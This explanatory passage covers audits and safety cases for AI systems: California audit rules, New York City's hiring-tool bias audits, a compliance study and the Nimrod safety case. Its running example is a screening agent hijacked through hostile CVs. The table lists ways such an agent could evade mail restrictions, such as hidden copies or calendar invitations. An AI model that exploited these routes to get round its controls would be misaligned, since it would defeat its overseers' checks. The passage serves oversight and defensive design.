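Few outsiders find logs and test results persuasive if the organisation chooses which ones to show. In an audit, an independent reviewer examines the evidence and reports whether the organisation has done what it claims or what the law requires.

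California regulations in force since January 2026 require certain businesses that handle a lot of personal data to have regular cybersecurity audits, which would cover the employer's management of its logs, among other controls. The largest businesses must certify their first audit by April 2028. The auditor may be an employee, provided that he is independent of the work he examines. He can't rely mainly on what managers tell him, so he would have to look at actual log entries. However, he could find every control in order without checking whether the model rejects good nurses.

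The state's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which covers developers of the most capable models, has weaker requirements for outside checks. A large developer must describe how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and disclose the extent to which they took part in assessing a new model. A developer that barely used third parties could comply by reporting that fact.

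New York City has gone further with hiring systems. Its Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, bars employers from using an automated tool for certain hiring decisions unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. If it selects 30% of men and 24% of women, the women's impact ratio is 24/30, or 0.8. The employer must publish a summary of the audit.

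Few employers appear to do so. In a 2024 study, Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found published audits from only 18. They couldn't tell how many of the others were breaking the law, because it applies only if the tool substantially assists or replaces a human decision, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs does. An employer can therefore avoid the audit by deciding that its recruiters make the real decisions. Records of the recruiters' approvals, including the four-second one, would be good evidence of whether that is true, but outsiders can't see them.

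### Safety cases

An audit usually compares a system with a list of requirements. In a safety case, the organisation must argue that its system is safe enough for a particular use and support each step of the argument with evidence. Engineers have long written safety cases for nuclear plants, railways and aircraft, and OpenAI put forward a proposal for them in September 2026.

A safety case for the screening agent might start with the claim that a hijacked agent can't send a fraudulent email to more than one candidate at a time. The employer would then break this into smaller claims:

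| Claim | Evidence | What a critic should ask |
|---|---|---|
| The mail service writes only to the applicant whose file is open | Its settings, and tests with hostile CVs | Can the agent add a hidden copy to someone else? |
| The agent has no other way to send messages | A list of its credentials and network connections | Could it put a message in a calendar invitation? |
| Staff would notice if either control failed | A daily comparison of the agent's log with the mail server's | Who does the comparison when that person is on holiday? |

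A safety case is useful because it reveals assumptions. On a checklist, an employer could truthfully report that it has restricted the agent's email access. In a safety case, the employer has to explain why that restriction is enough, and a critic can then notice that calendar invitations also carry text to people outside the organization.

The weakness of a safety case is that the organisation writing it usually wants a particular answer. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the case was badly prepared and missed the dangers that led to the fire, partly because many people assumed that an aircraft with a long service record was already safe.

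AI developers may face the same temptation, since a finished safety case could allow them to release a model. The reviewer should gain nothing from the release and be able to both read the argument and test the system. For the screening agent, the employer could pay an outside tester to try to email all 5,000 people on the mailing list, then give the tester the safety case to see which of its claims the test disproved.
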